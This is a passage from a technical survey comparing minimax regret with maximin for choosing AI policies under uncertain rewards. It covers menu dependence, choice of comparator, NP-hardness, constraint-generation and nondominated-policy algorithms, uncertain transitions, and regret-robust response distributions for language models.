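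Savage also complained that maximin can make evidence useless. Manski gives an example in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. A planner knows the success rate of an existing treatment and must decide, after an experiment, whether to switch patients to a new one. Any rule that sometimes adopts the new treatment will occasionally adopt it when it is worse, because experiments are noisy. The worst case for such a rule is therefore below the known success rate, so under maximin the planner keeps the old treatment whatever the experimental results. When every success rate is possible for the new treatment, the minimax-regret rule is close to the obvious rule of adopting the new treatment if it did better in the experiment.

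Savage suggested minimax regret but, as Regan and Boutilier note, he did not endorse it. He thought that an individual always has some opinion about which states are likely and should maximise expected utility, a view he supported with axioms in 1954. He saw more use for minimax regret in group decisions, where members may hold different opinions. A group that follows the criterion chooses the act that departs least from what its most dissatisfied member wanted. By 1961 he had concluded that the minimax approach to statistics had failed.

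### No common zero, but a common unit

A cautious planner that compares absolute values must choose a zero point for each candidate reward. Minimising regret doesn't require this choice, because adding a constant to every policy's value under one reward changes the best value and the chosen policy's value equally, so the difference between them, which is the regret, stays the same. Potential-based shaping has no effect on regret for the same reason.

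Multiplying a reward by a constant does affect regret. The table gives the best choices, with mixtures allowed, after two changes to r2.

| Change to r2 | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | C | 3/8 A, 5/8 B |
| Add 10 to every policy's value | 3/4 A, 1/4 B | 3/8 A, 5/8 B |
| Double every policy's value | B | 1/6 A, 5/6 B |

The addition does not change the designers' preferences between policies, but A, B and C are now worth 10, 14 and 15 under r2. B and C now earn less under r1 than under r2, and A is the best policy under r1, so maximin gives most weight to A. The resulting mixture is worth 11 under either reward.

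Anderson and Zachary give a practical example of such an addition. Britain may come to heat many of its homes with hydrogen, and someone planning how much electricity generation to build has to allow for that possibility. The hydrogen infrastructure would cost the same whatever the planner decides about generation, yet that cost would strongly influence a plan that minimises the worst total cost. It cancels out of regret, which is convenient because such costs are often hard to estimate.

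A coin toss can have the same effect on maximin. Suppose that on half of all days, chosen at random, a fixed program worth 0 under r1 and 20 under r2 runs instead of the chosen policy. The averages become 6 and 10 for A, 4 and 12 for B, and 2.5 and 12.5 for C, so maximin switches from C to A, even though the designers have no influence over those days. Every regret halves, so the minimax-regret choice stays the same. Decision theorists call this property independence. Gulko and Leung (2015), in *Maximin Safety*, list it among the axioms that minimax regret satisfies and maximin violates.

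Doubling r2 also doubles the regrets under it, from 5, 1 and 0 to 10, 2 and 0. If p is the share of A in a mixture of A and B, the regret is 4(1 − p) under r1 and 2 + 8p under r2. Both equal about 3.3 at p = 1/6. A reward function with large values can dominate the maximum regret in this way, so the designers have to ensure that a point represents the same amount of value under every candidate.

Putting the candidate rewards in a common unit is easy if they all measure money. It is much harder if each represents a different person's ratings, since one person's five points may matter less to them than another person's two. One option is to divide each reward by the gap between its best and worst policies, which is 7 for r1 and 5 for r2. The share of A is then 13/48, or about 27%. But there is no strong reason to think that each candidate's full range matters equally, and the result now depends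 on how bad the worst policy is. Maximin and expected value also need a common unit, so this problem is not a reason to prefer either of them to regret.

### How an unused option can change the choice

The classic objection to minimax regret concerns policies that nobody chooses. Suppose the designers have to pick a single policy without randomising, and somebody proposes a policy D worth 0 under r1 and 12 under r2. D raises the best value under r2 from 5 to 12, so every other policy's regret under r2 rises by 7.

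| Policy | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Adding D changes the choice from B to C, although B and C are unchanged and the designers don't want D.

The problem remains even if mixtures are allowed. The best mixtures here include D, but suppose D were instead worth −20 under r1 and 7 under r2. It would then do too badly under r1 to be used in the best mixture, but adding it as an option would still raise the other policies' regrets under r2 by 2. The best mixture would change from 3/8 A and 5/8 B to 1/8 A and 7/8 B.

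The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He defended independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) shows formally that no fixed ranking of options can describe a regret minimiser's choices, because the ranking would have to change with the list of options. A fixed ranking can describe choices based on worst-case expected utility, which includes maximin.

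Comparing options two at a time can even produce a cycle of choices. For example, under three candidate rewards, policy X might be worth (2, 0, 1), Y (1, 2, 0) and Z (0, 1, 2). If only X and Y are available, X can fall short of Y by 2, while Y can fall short of X by at most 1, so the designers choose Y. By the same reasoning, they choose Z over Y and X over Z. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example.

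Anderson and Zachary also prove that somebody can make any option that is strictly the best in one scenario the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable rival. For example, proposing a policy worth 20 under r1 and −10 under r2 would make the designers choose A. A's maximum regret would then be 8, against 12 for B and 15 for both C and the new policy. Anderson and Zachary worry that a firm bidding for a public project could submit an extra bid purely to make its main one look better.

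A related difficulty affects both minimax regret and maximin. Suppose that doing a project loses 3 in one scenario and skipping it loses 4 in the other. Both rules favour doing the project, because its worst loss is smaller. With two identical projects, however, doing both risks a loss of 6, skipping both risks 8, and doing one risks 4, so both rules favour doing just one. Minimising the maximum regret of each part of a task separately may therefore produce a different policy from minimising it for the whole task.

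### Replies to the objection

Adding a policy changes the regret of the existing policies only if the new one is strictly the best under at least one reward in R, so a policy that is worse than another under every reward never changes the choice. Gulko and Leung note that people don't meet even this weaker standard. In one experiment they describe, 36% of participants chose a pen over $6, but 46% of a second group chose the same pen when an uglier one was also available.

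Anderson and Zachary also prove that a rule based on regret must be menu-dependent unless it uses probabilities. Suppose a rule ranks three or more policies by a continuous, non-decreasing function of their regrets. Improving a third policy under one reward can raise the regrets of two others under that reward by equal amounts. If irrelevant alternatives are not to matter, the ranking of those two must stay the same after every such change. The rule must then rank policies by a weighted sum of their regrets, with the weights acting as probabilities. Minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected value, so this is the Bayesian rule.

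Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of Chernoff's principle as the observable sign that a person perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty they don't express as probabilities. On this reading, violations are to be expected when probabilities are missing. Critics can reply that maximin doesn't use probabilities either and has no menu dependence. But maximin fails the coin-toss test above, so designers without probabilities have to decide whether menu dependence or failing that test is the worse flaw.

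A more radical reply denies that consistency across menus matters. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that decision makers want to choose well from the options they actually face, whatever they would have chosen from a different set. He notes that Chernoff reported a feeling about what is reasonable and never argued that regret minimisers end up worse off. For Manski, the only rule everyone should accept when there are no probabilities is to avoid dominated options, meaning those for which some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Minimax regret is then one reasonable way to choose among the rest, as are maximin and expected utility.

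The objection is also somewhat weaker in an MDP, where the menu is the set of all achievable policies. The states, actions and transitions determine this set, so proposing another policy doesn't change it, but giving the agent a new action does. A robot given a tool may behave differently even if it never uses it, because using the tool would have been best under some candidate reward. If the candidates represent different users, this change in behaviour may even be appropriate, as Savage argued in the case of groups. The users who would have wanted the tool used now have a stronger complaint, and a fair compromise might take it into account.

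Manski's reply covers a single choice and is less convincing if evidence arrives between planning and deployment. Suppose the designers will run a test that points to the true reward 80% of the time. The minimax-regret plan is to deploy A if the test points to r1, and otherwise to deploy C with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7. Its maximum regret is about 1.2. But both rewards are still possible after the test, because it is sometimes wrong. Designers who then apply the criterion afresh will return to deploying A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8, whatever the test showed.

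Lim and Park (2026) study this kind of inconsistency in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. A minimax-regret plan agrees with what a Bayesian would do after seeing the evidence, provided the Bayesian started from the least favourable prior, the one that makes the unavoidable expected regret as large as possible. In the example, that prior gives r1 a probability of 4/7 with the test and 1/2 without it. These probabilities come from the available plans and the criterion, and need not match the designers' beliefs. Lim and Park suggest asking whether it would be reasonable to act on the updated prior after seeing the evidence. Designers who would not do so should expect to abandon the plan. The problem doesn't arise if each answer rules some rewards out entirely and the designers recompute the policy for the smaller set.

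### Choosing the comparator

Gulko and Leung give one formula that covers several criteria. In the terms used here, it scores a policy by

min over r in R of ( r·f − t(r) )

where t(r) is the comparator, the value that the policy has to live up to under reward r. Setting t(r) to zero gives maximin, and setting it to the best achievable value gives minimax regret. Their own proposal, maximin safety, sets it to the value of the worst available policy, so the designers look for the largest guaranteed margin over the worst they could have done. Anderson and Zachary consider the mean and the median of the available options.

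The table shows which single policy each comparator selects, before and after D is added to the list. The reference policy in the last row is worth 4 under r1 and 1 under r2.

| Comparator | Choice among A, B and C | Choice after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | C | C |
| Best policy | B | C |
| Worst policy | B | C |
| Mean of the policies | B | B and C tie |
| Median of the policies | B | B |
| Reference policy | B | B |

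The median is harder to manipulate because one extreme option barely moves it. The median under r2 stays at 4.5 however high D's value is there. One extreme option can move the mean a long way, and Anderson and Zachary's result about adding a suitable rival applies to the mean too. In an MDP, however, the designers would have to decide how to count infinitely many policies to define a median, and most of those would be policies that nobody would deploy.

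Most work on regret compares a policy with the best one, which can mean the best of all policies or the best of those the designers could deploy. Suppose A breaks a safety rule, leaving B and C. If A still counts as a comparator, B has regrets of 4 and 1 under the two reward functions and C has regrets of 7 and 0, so B has the lower maximum regret. If only B and C count, the regrets are 0 and 1 for B and 3 and 0 for C. The best mixture is then 3/4 B and 1/4 C, with a maximum regret of 0.75.

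The designers could not have avoided the loss relative to A, so the argument from blame favours the narrower comparison. Lim and Park also define regret against the best feasible rule. The wider comparison has a practical advantage when the restriction comes from training, for example because the policy is a small neural network. For a known reward, finding the best policy of all is ordinary planning, but finding the best one that a given network can represent may be much harder. The designers can also use the wider comparison to see how much they might gain from a better network.

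When policies are compared with a fixed reference policy, adding options cannot change how the existing ones rank. The comparison also cancels any constant added to the reward function, as regret does. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses this comparison when the uncertainty is about how the environment behaves rather than about the reward. Its method improves on the baseline in states where the model is accurate and falls back on it elsewhere. Finding the best policy by this standard is NP-hard in the paper's setting, so the method uses an approximation.

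However, the result depends on the reference policy. If B is the reference in the example, no other policy matches it under both rewards, so the designers keep B. If C is the reference, they keep C, even though it earns 7 less than A under r1. Comparing C with the best policy under r1 would have revealed that loss. A reference policy therefore suits designers whose priority is to avoid making things worse, while regret suits those who are also accountable for missed improvements.

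### When a guaranteed floor matters more

A policy can have low regret and still earn a low value. The best mixture of A and B may earn only 2.5, while C always earns at least 5. A fall from 12 to 9.5 and a fall from 5 to 2.5 both count as a regret of 2.5, but for many purposes they are not equally bad. If a patient needs a value of at least 4 to stay out of danger, only the second fall puts the patient in danger.

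A policy with maximum regret δ earns at least the best achievable value minus δ under each reward function, so in the example it earns at least 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. But the designers can't choose this minimum, and it may be lower than they can accept.

A floor makes sense only if the critical level means the same thing under every candidate reward. This is plausible for a budget or a limit on blood glucose. Candidates learned from human comparisons may have no such level, because comparisons reveal only differences in value. The floor that maximin protects would then be arbitrary.

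Designers who have a meaningful floor for a policy's value can combine the two criteria. They consider only policies that meet the floor under every reward in R, then choose the one with the smallest maximum regret. In the example, a floor of 4 gives B, which has a maximum regret of 4. Raising the floor to 5 leaves only C and increases the maximum regret to 7.

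## Computing minimax regret

Minimax regret is easy to compute when only a few reward functions remain plausible. The designers first solve an ordinary MDP for each reward rⱼ to get its best achievable value, V*(rⱼ). They then solve one linear program, which minimises δ subject to the balance equations on f and

V*(rⱼ) − rⱼ·f ≤ δ for every reward rⱼ on the list

When R is a polytope, it usually has too many corners to treat this way. If each of 900 state-action pairs has its own lower and upper bound, the set has 2⁹⁰⁰ corners. Maximin uses only the corner where every reward is at its lower bound, but under regret the worst corner depends on the policy, and most of the computation goes into finding it. For language models that write a single response, some uncertainty sets allow closed-form solutions.

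### Why the worst reward is hard to find

For a fixed policy f, a maximin adversary minimises r·f, which is linear in r. A regret adversary picks a reward and a rival policy together and maximises

V*(r) − r·f, where V*(r) is the largest value of r·g over all rivals g

V*(r) is convex (its graph curves upwards) because it is the largest of many linear functions of r. Convex functions are easy to minimise, since any point lower than its surroundings is the lowest overall, but they are hard to maximise. A search can reach a corner of R that is worse for the policy than all the neighbouring corners, while the worst corner is somewhere else. Duality reduced maximin to a single linear program, but it does not help here because r·g multiplies two unknowns.

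The designers' side of the problem is still easy because they are minimising a convex function. For any fixed reward and rival, regret is linear in f, so maximum regret is convex in f.

Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, even if only the rewards are uncertain. No method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The result concerns the hardest cases, so a method may still be fast on the problems designers actually have.

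The usual way to solve an MDP is dynamic programming, which works backwards one step at a time. Regan and Boutilier rejected it for regret because an adversary who can set the rewards separately at each step has too much power. Suppose an agent can stop and earn 1, or continue to a second state. There it can go left, for a reward between 0 and 2.5, or right, for a reward between 0 and 1. Ignoring discounting, the three deterministic policies have these maximum regrets:

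- Stopping has a maximum regret of 1.5, because going left may be worth 2.5.
- Continuing and going left has a maximum regret of 1, because left may be worth 0 and neither alternative is worth more than 1.
- Continuing and going right has a maximum regret of 2.5.

A step-by-step calculation gives the second policy a loss of 1 for continuing, assuming that left and right are both worth 0, and another loss of 1 for going left, assuming that right is worth 1. The total is 2, so stopping looks better. But right can't be worth both 0 and 1, and no other policy could have earned both the reward for stopping and the reward for going right.

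### Constraint generation

Regan and Boutilier's method, first presented in 2009, holds the reward fixed for the whole run. It keeps a list of pairs, each with a reward and a rival policy, and alternates between solving two problems.

1. The master problem is a linear program. It finds the policy f with the smallest maximum regret δ against the pairs on the list, so r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every listed pair (r, g).
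2. The subproblem takes that policy and searches the whole of R for the reward and rival that give it the largest regret.

The master problem's δ is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because its adversary can use only the listed pairs. The subproblem's answer is an upper bound, because it is the maximum regret of a feasible policy. If the two bounds are equal, that policy is optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new pair to the list and repeats the process.

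In the running example, suppose the list starts with the reward r1 and the rival A. The solution to the master problem is A, which has no regret against this pair, so δ = 0. The subproblem then shows that A has a regret of 5 against C under r2. The minimax regret therefore lies between 0 and 5, and the pair (r2, C) joins the list. In the second round, the master problem limits the regret under both rewards. Its solution is the mixture 3/8 A and 5/8 B, with δ = 2.5. The subproblem gives no regret above 2.5 for this mixture, so the method stops. The mixture is mostly B, although B was never on the list as a rival.

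The subproblem is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each state s and action a, the variable I(s, a) is 1 if the rival takes a in s and 0 otherwise, and exactly one action per state gets a 1. V(s) is the rival's value from state s, and Q(s, a) is r(s, a) plus γ times the expected V of the next state. The program maximises the rival's starting value minus r·f, subject to

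V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M·(1 − I(s, a))

For the action the rival takes, the last term is zero, so V(s) can't exceed that action's value. For the other actions, M is so large that the constraint has no effect. This removes the product of two unknowns but adds a binary variable for every state-action pair. The same r appears in all the constraints, so the adversary can't change the reward partway through.

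Almost all the computing time goes into this subproblem. Regan and Boutilier tested the method on random MDPs with five actions and found the exact version feasible only for small ones. Many of their experiments used ten states. But the gap between the two bounds shrank quickly in the early rounds, so designers can stop early with a policy whose maximum regret they know.

Regan and Boutilier can also let I(s, a) take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into an ordinary linear program. V(s) may then include a fraction of M and be too high. They therefore keep only the reward that the relaxed program returns and solve an ordinary MDP with it to get an actual rival policy. This reward always lies in R, but another reward in R may cause more regret, so equal bounds no longer prove that the policy is optimal. The master problem's δ is still a valid lower bound. On random MDPs, the computed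 minimax regret was off by well under 10% on average, and the relaxed subproblem's error did not grow with the number of states. For the toy data centre with 900 state-action pairs, each computation took under three seconds.

When the problem is too large for any of these programs, reinforcement learning can replace exact planning. MIRROR (2021) plans patrols for rangers who don't know how poachers will respond. It treats the problem as a game between the rangers and an adversary who sets the uncertain parameters, and uses reinforcement learning to find good moves for both. However, a learned move may not be the best one available. If the adversary has learned poorly, the rangers' policy looks safer than it is, and the bounds are no longer guaranteed. Other methods that train neural networks have to estimate regret itself from training runs.

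### Policies that are best for some reward

For any reward the adversary picks, the rival policy that maximizes regret is the one that is optimal for that reward. The adversary therefore only needs to consider policies that are optimal for at least one reward in R, which are called nondominated policies.

Suppose R contains r1, r2 and every weighted average of the two, and let w be the weight on r1. Then A is worth 12w, B is worth 4 + 4w, and C is worth 5 for every w. C is optimal for w up to 1/4, B from 1/4 to 1/2, and A from 1/2 upwards, so all three are nondominated, even though B is not optimal under r1 or r2 alone.

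With a full list of nondominated policies, designers can replace the mixed-integer subproblem with one small linear program for each listed policy g, which maximises r·g − r·f over R. The program with the highest value gives the next pair of g and r for the master problem. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) reports that this took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version on random MDPs with three to seven states and five actions. The paper also tested Xu and Mannor's approach, which puts all the nondominated policies into one large linear program and took more than 100 seconds once there were over 1,000 of them.

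Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, πWitness, finds these policies. It starts a list with one policy that is optimal for an arbitrary reward in R. It then tries adjusting each listed policy to take a different action once, in one state, and follow the old policy afterwards. If the list is incomplete, at least one adjusted policy must beat every listed policy under some reward in R. A linear program searches for such a reward. If it finds one, the algorithm uses ordinary planning to find the optimal policy for that reward and adds it to the list. The list is complete when the search finds no such reward for any adjusted policy.

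The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of nondominated policies. Minimax regret can therefore be computed in polynomial time for any class of MDPs in which that number grows only polynomially, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

In practice, the number of nondominated policies depends much more on how many separate numbers define the reward than on how many states there are. These are averages over 20 random MDPs with 64 states:

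| Numbers defining the reward | Nondominated policies | Time to find them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

When the reward depended on two features of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from about 3 to 11. But if every state-action pair has its own uncertain reward, even an MDP with a handful of states can have more than 1,000. So the method suits problems where a few features determine the reward.

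### Working with an incomplete list

Designers can also stop adding policies before the list is complete. Let ε be the largest gap, across all possible rewards, between the best achievable value and the value of the best listed policy. Regan and Boutilier prove that the computed minimax regret is then at most ε too low, and that the resulting policy's maximum regret is within 2ε of the smallest possible.

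In the example, suppose the list contains only A and C. Both are worth 5 when w = 5/12. B is worth about 5.67 there, so ε is about 0.67. Omitting B does no harm here, because the worst rewards for the best mixture are r1 and r2, under which A and C are optimal.

πWitness can keep the list short by first exploring around the policies that improved the list most. On random MDPs with 256 states, five actions and six numbers defining the reward, 500 policies were enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took just under two hours on average, but the designers need to prepare the list only once. Each minimax-regret computation then took less than 0.4 seconds.

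πWitness does not calculate ε, however, so its users don't know how good their list is. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, fix this by dividing R into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within each region, the error is convex in r and so is largest at a corner. Their algorithm solves an ordinary MDP at every corner and adds the optimal policy for the corner with the largest error. With A and C on the list, the regions meet at w = 5/12, and solving the MDP for that average reward yields B. The algorithm stops once ε falls below a chosen limit. In tests with 128 states, ε fell below 1% of its starting value after 500 policies.

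The list can also shrink as designers learn more about the reward. Each new answer removes part of R, so some policies are no longer optimal for any remaining reward function. A small linear program identifies these policies, and removing them makes room for more relevant ones. Regan and Boutilier tried this on a model of a system that guides people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The model had 3,012 state-action pairs and 12 uncertain numbers in its reward function. They limited the list to what a computer could process in one second, which was under 5% of all nondominated policies. With a fixed list, the upper bound on minimax regret stopped falling at about 18% of its starting value. When the algorithm used the ten seconds between questions to update the list, the bound reached zero after about 60 answers.

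*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) gives a faster way to build the list. A policy is optimal for a reward if changing its action in any single state would not raise its value. This gives one linear inequality per state-action pair, and together the inequalities define the region of R where the policy is optimal. These regions cover R without gaps, so the algorithm starts in one and crosses each of its boundaries in turn. At each boundary, it uses a linear program to look for a reward just on the other side, then finds the optimal policy for that reward by ordinary planning.

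None of these steps takes longer as the list grows, so the total time is proportional to the number of nondominated policies. πWitness slows down as it runs because its linear programs gain a constraint with every policy it finds. Oh and Kim measured speed-ups of several orders of magnitude.

They also tested a faster version that follows random straight lines through R and collects the policies whose regions the lines cross. On problems with 64 states, five actions and an average of about 10,700 nondominated policies, it brought the error in minimax regret below 1% in 33 seconds. πWitness did not reach that level within the 20-minute time limit. But the faster version also collects many policies that contribute little. To get the error below 10%, it needed 575 policies (in 19 seconds), while πWitness needed 56 (in 147 seconds). A longer list makes every later computation slower, so πWitness's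 extra preparation time can be worthwhile if the designers will recompute the policy often.

### When the transitions are uncertain too

All of these methods rely on a policy having the same occupancy measure under every reward function. If the transition probabilities are also uncertain, the same policy visits states at different rates in each candidate MDP, and its value is no longer linear in the uncertain parameters.

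The worst case may then lie in the interior of the uncertainty set. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single uncertain probability x, which ranges from 0 to 1. One policy can return to the uncertain transition repeatedly, while another faces it only once. The first policy's lead over the second is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), which is zero at both extremes and peaks at about 0.07 when x is about 0.54. Checking only the extremes would therefore suggest that the two policies were equally good. The paper also proves that finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard, even when the uncertainties in different state-action pairs are independent. Even computing the maximum regret of a given policy is coNP-hard, so neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

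In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues draw a finite sample of MDPs and minimise the largest regret over the sample. Each sampled MDP fixes all the rewards and probabilities together, so the sample preserves any links between them. For example, if a storm slows a robot everywhere, all the slow transitions appear in the same sampled MDP. The regret guarantee covers only the sampled MDPs, so the sample has to include the difficult ones.

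Planning for even a short list of MDPs is hard if their transitions differ. Lutz and colleagues prove this with a reduction from 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses. They build one MDP per clause. All the MDPs share a chain of states, one per variable, and the agent chooses true or false in each state. Ignoring discounting, the agent earns 1 if one of its choices satisfies that MDP's clause. Any single clause can be satisfied, so the best achievable value in each MDP is 1. A policy with zero regret in every MDP therefore satisfies all the clauses at once, so finding one solves the 3-SAT problem.

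For the sampled problem, Ahmed and colleagues wrote a mixed-integer program that finds the best deterministic policy whose actions depend only on the current state. They also proposed a substitute for regret that is easier to compute. It compares each action's immediate cost with the lowest immediate cost in the same state and adds up the differences along the way. This substitute can favor the worse choice. For example, an agent might choose between finishing at a cost of 1 and taking a free action that leads to a state where the only action costs 10. The substitute is 1 for the first choice and 0 for the second, because the cost of 10 is the lowest available in its state. The true regrets are 0 and 9.

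### Splitting regret into steps

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, show how to divide regret between steps correctly. In a single known MDP, let the gap of an action be its cost plus the lowest achievable expected cost afterwards, minus the lowest achievable expected cost from the current state. A policy's regret then satisfies

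regret(s) = average over the policy's actions of [ gap(s, a) + expected regret(next state) ]

In the example above, the gap is 0 for paying 1 at once and 0 + 10 − 1 = 9 for the free first step, which are the true regrets. The formula works because each step's gap adds the lowest achievable cost from the next state, and the next step's gap subtracts it. This leaves the policy's total cost minus the lowest total cost from the start.

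Rigter and colleagues let an adversary choose one of the sampled MDPs at every step, which makes dynamic programming possible. The adversary can combine parts of different MDPs that could never occur together, so the computed value is an upper bound on the policy's maximum regret.

Rigter and colleagues present the method as exact when the uncertainties in different state-action pairs are independent. They argue that an adversary who can choose separately for every pair gains nothing by also choosing step by step. But each gap includes the best achievable cost from the states involved, which depends on rewards elsewhere in the MDP. In the stop-or-continue example, the rewards for left and right are independent, yet the step-by-step calculation assigns a regret of 2 to a policy whose maximum regret is 1, and it recommends a worse policy. It is therefore safer to treat the result as an upper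 bound even when the uncertainties are independent.

For linked uncertainties, Rigter and colleagues weaken the adversary by making it keep the same MDP for n steps at a time. The agent commits to a plan for those n steps, which may depend on the state and the time. Doubling n never makes the best achievable bound worse, and as n grows, the problem approaches the original one. The computation grows quickly with n because each update solves a mixed-integer program whose size grows with kⁿ, where k is the number of states that can follow each action. The total number of states affects the number of programs but not the size of each.

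They tested the method on three problems: choosing treatments for patients who respond differently, with 140 combinations of health and day; navigating a disaster area with uncertain obstacles; and steering an underwater glider through the Norwegian Sea when the departure time, and so the current, was unknown. Larger values of n clearly reduced maximum regret. Ahmed and colleagues' mixed-integer program did well on the smaller problems but could not solve the medical one within the ten-minute limit, and their step-by-step substitute often did poorly. With large enough n, the new method beat the mixed-integer program's optimal policy because its plans can change with time, unlike that policy's actions.

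### Exact search and small sets of policies

Lutz and colleagues' algorithm, KAPS, searches for the best deterministic policy by branch and bound. It divides the policies into groups by requiring or forbidding certain actions in certain states. For each group, it solves every candidate MDP under those restrictions and compares the result with the MDP's optimal value without them. The largest shortfall is a lower bound on the maximum regret of every policy in the group, since no policy in the group can do better in an MDP than the group's best policy for that MDP. If the bound is at least as high as the maximum regret of a policy already found, the algorithm discards the group.

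KAPS and earlier methods were run on 13 problems with a five-minute limit. For five of these problems, the table gives the maximum regret of the policy each method found. "Best of the individual policies" solves each MDP on its own and keeps whichever policy has the lowest maximum regret.

| Problem | States | MDPs | Best of the individual policies | Rigter and colleagues, n = 3 | Mixed-integer program | KAPS |
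|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | 35 | 5 | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Disaster rescue, large | 100 | 20 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Machine maintenance, large | 501 | 18 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

KAPS proved its policy optimal on nine of the 13 problems, and the mixed-integer program did so on three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rigter and colleagues' method, because much of its advantage came from plans that change with time. Lutz and colleagues allowed only policies that ignore time. The simplest method is worth trying first, because it took about a second at most and matched the best result on five of the 13 problems.

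These policies are all deterministic, so even one proved optimal in that class may do worse than a mixture, as B does in the running example. Lutz and colleagues consider this restriction mild on their benchmarks and leave randomised policies to future work.

KAPS can also compute a set of k policies for cases where someone will identify the true MDP just before deployment. An outer search decides which candidate MDPs should share a policy, and an inner search finds the best policy for each group. Going from one policy to two removed all regret in a power-management problem and in the smallest frozen-lake problem, and it reduced regret substantially in the others. Adding more policies helped less. On the maintenance problem with k = 2, KAPS found provably optimal pairs of policies within about 100 seconds, with up to 501 states or up to 100 candidate MDPs.

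Engelen and colleagues study sets of policies for agents that have to work out which MDP they are in while they act. In their example, a motor slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1, and a setting c, which must be a multiple of 1/8, succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The best single setting, 1/2, has a maximum regret of 1/4. Preparing three evenly spaced settings reduces this to 1/16, and five reduce it to 1/64. These figures apply when the agent uses the best prepared setting from the start, and they exclude any loss while it finds that setting. When the uncertainty is about the reward, acting does not reveal which policy to use, so preparing several helps only if people learn more about what they want before choosing one.

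## Whether regret gives up less performance than worst-case value

Minimax regret is meant to protect against a wrong reward while giving up less performance than maximin. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the same language model with each criterion. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimisation, minimises the maximum regret over all lists of scores close enough to the proxy's.

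### One prompt and a budget of errors

If the policy can set its response probabilities separately for each prompt, the problem splits into one problem per prompt. A real network shares its parameters between prompts, so it can only approximate the separate solutions.

For one prompt, let rₖ be the proxy score of response k and πₖ the probability that the policy gives that response. The true rewards may differ from the proxy scores by errors whose absolute values sum to at most δ. The policy's worst-case value is then its proxy value, Σ πₖ·rₖ, minus the 1-norm penalty described earlier, which is δ times the largest πₖ.

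To find the maximum regret, consider a rival that always gives response k. Such rivals are enough, because under any known reward some single response is best. If the adversary raises the reward of response k by δ, the rival gains δ and the policy gains δπₖ, so the rival's lead grows by δ(1 − πₖ). Lowering the reward of another response j would increase the lead by only δπⱼ, which is never more, since πⱼ and πₖ add up to at most one. Therefore

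maximum regret = max over k of [ rₖ + δ(1 − πₖ) ] − Σ πₖ·rₖ

A value adversary lowers the reward of the policy's most common response, while a regret adversary raises the reward of a good response that the policy gives too rarely.

### The water-filling rule

The largest value of rₖ − δπₖ determines the adversary's choice, and giving response k more often lowers that response's value. To keep every value at or below some level t, the policy must give each response that scores above t a probability of at least (rₖ − t)/δ. Any remaining probability should go to the top-scoring response, which earns the most under the proxy.

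Lowering the level t by one point reduces the adversary's side of the formula by one point. It also moves 1/δ of probability from the top response to each of the other responses above the level, which reduces the proxy reward by (r₁ − rₖ)/δ for each. The designers should therefore keep lowering the level as long as the gaps r₁ − rₖ for all responses above it sum to no more than δ. They also have to stop when the required probabilities add up to one. Wang and colleagues call this a water-filling rule.

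Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. The level can fall to 1.5, where the first response needs a probability of (3 − 1.5)/2 = 0.75 and the second needs (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25. The regret-robust policy is (0.75, 0.25, 0). Its proxy value is 2.75, and its maximum regret is 0.75, against either of the first two responses. Always giving the first response has a maximum regret of 1, because the second might be worth 4.

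The value-robust policy divides its probability equally among the k highest-scoring responses, where k maximises their average score minus δ/k. For k = 1, 2 and 3, this difference is 1, 1.5 and 1, so the policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and its worst-case value is 1.5. Its maximum regret is also 1.5, higher than that of the policy that maximises the proxy.

| δ | Regret-robust policy | Value-robust policy |
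|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 4 | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 20 | (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

Neither robust policy hedges if δ is smaller than the gap between the two best scores. As δ grows, both policies approach the uniform distribution, but the regret-robust policy does so more slowly and keeps favouring higher scores along the way.

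### If the proxy ranks responses correctly

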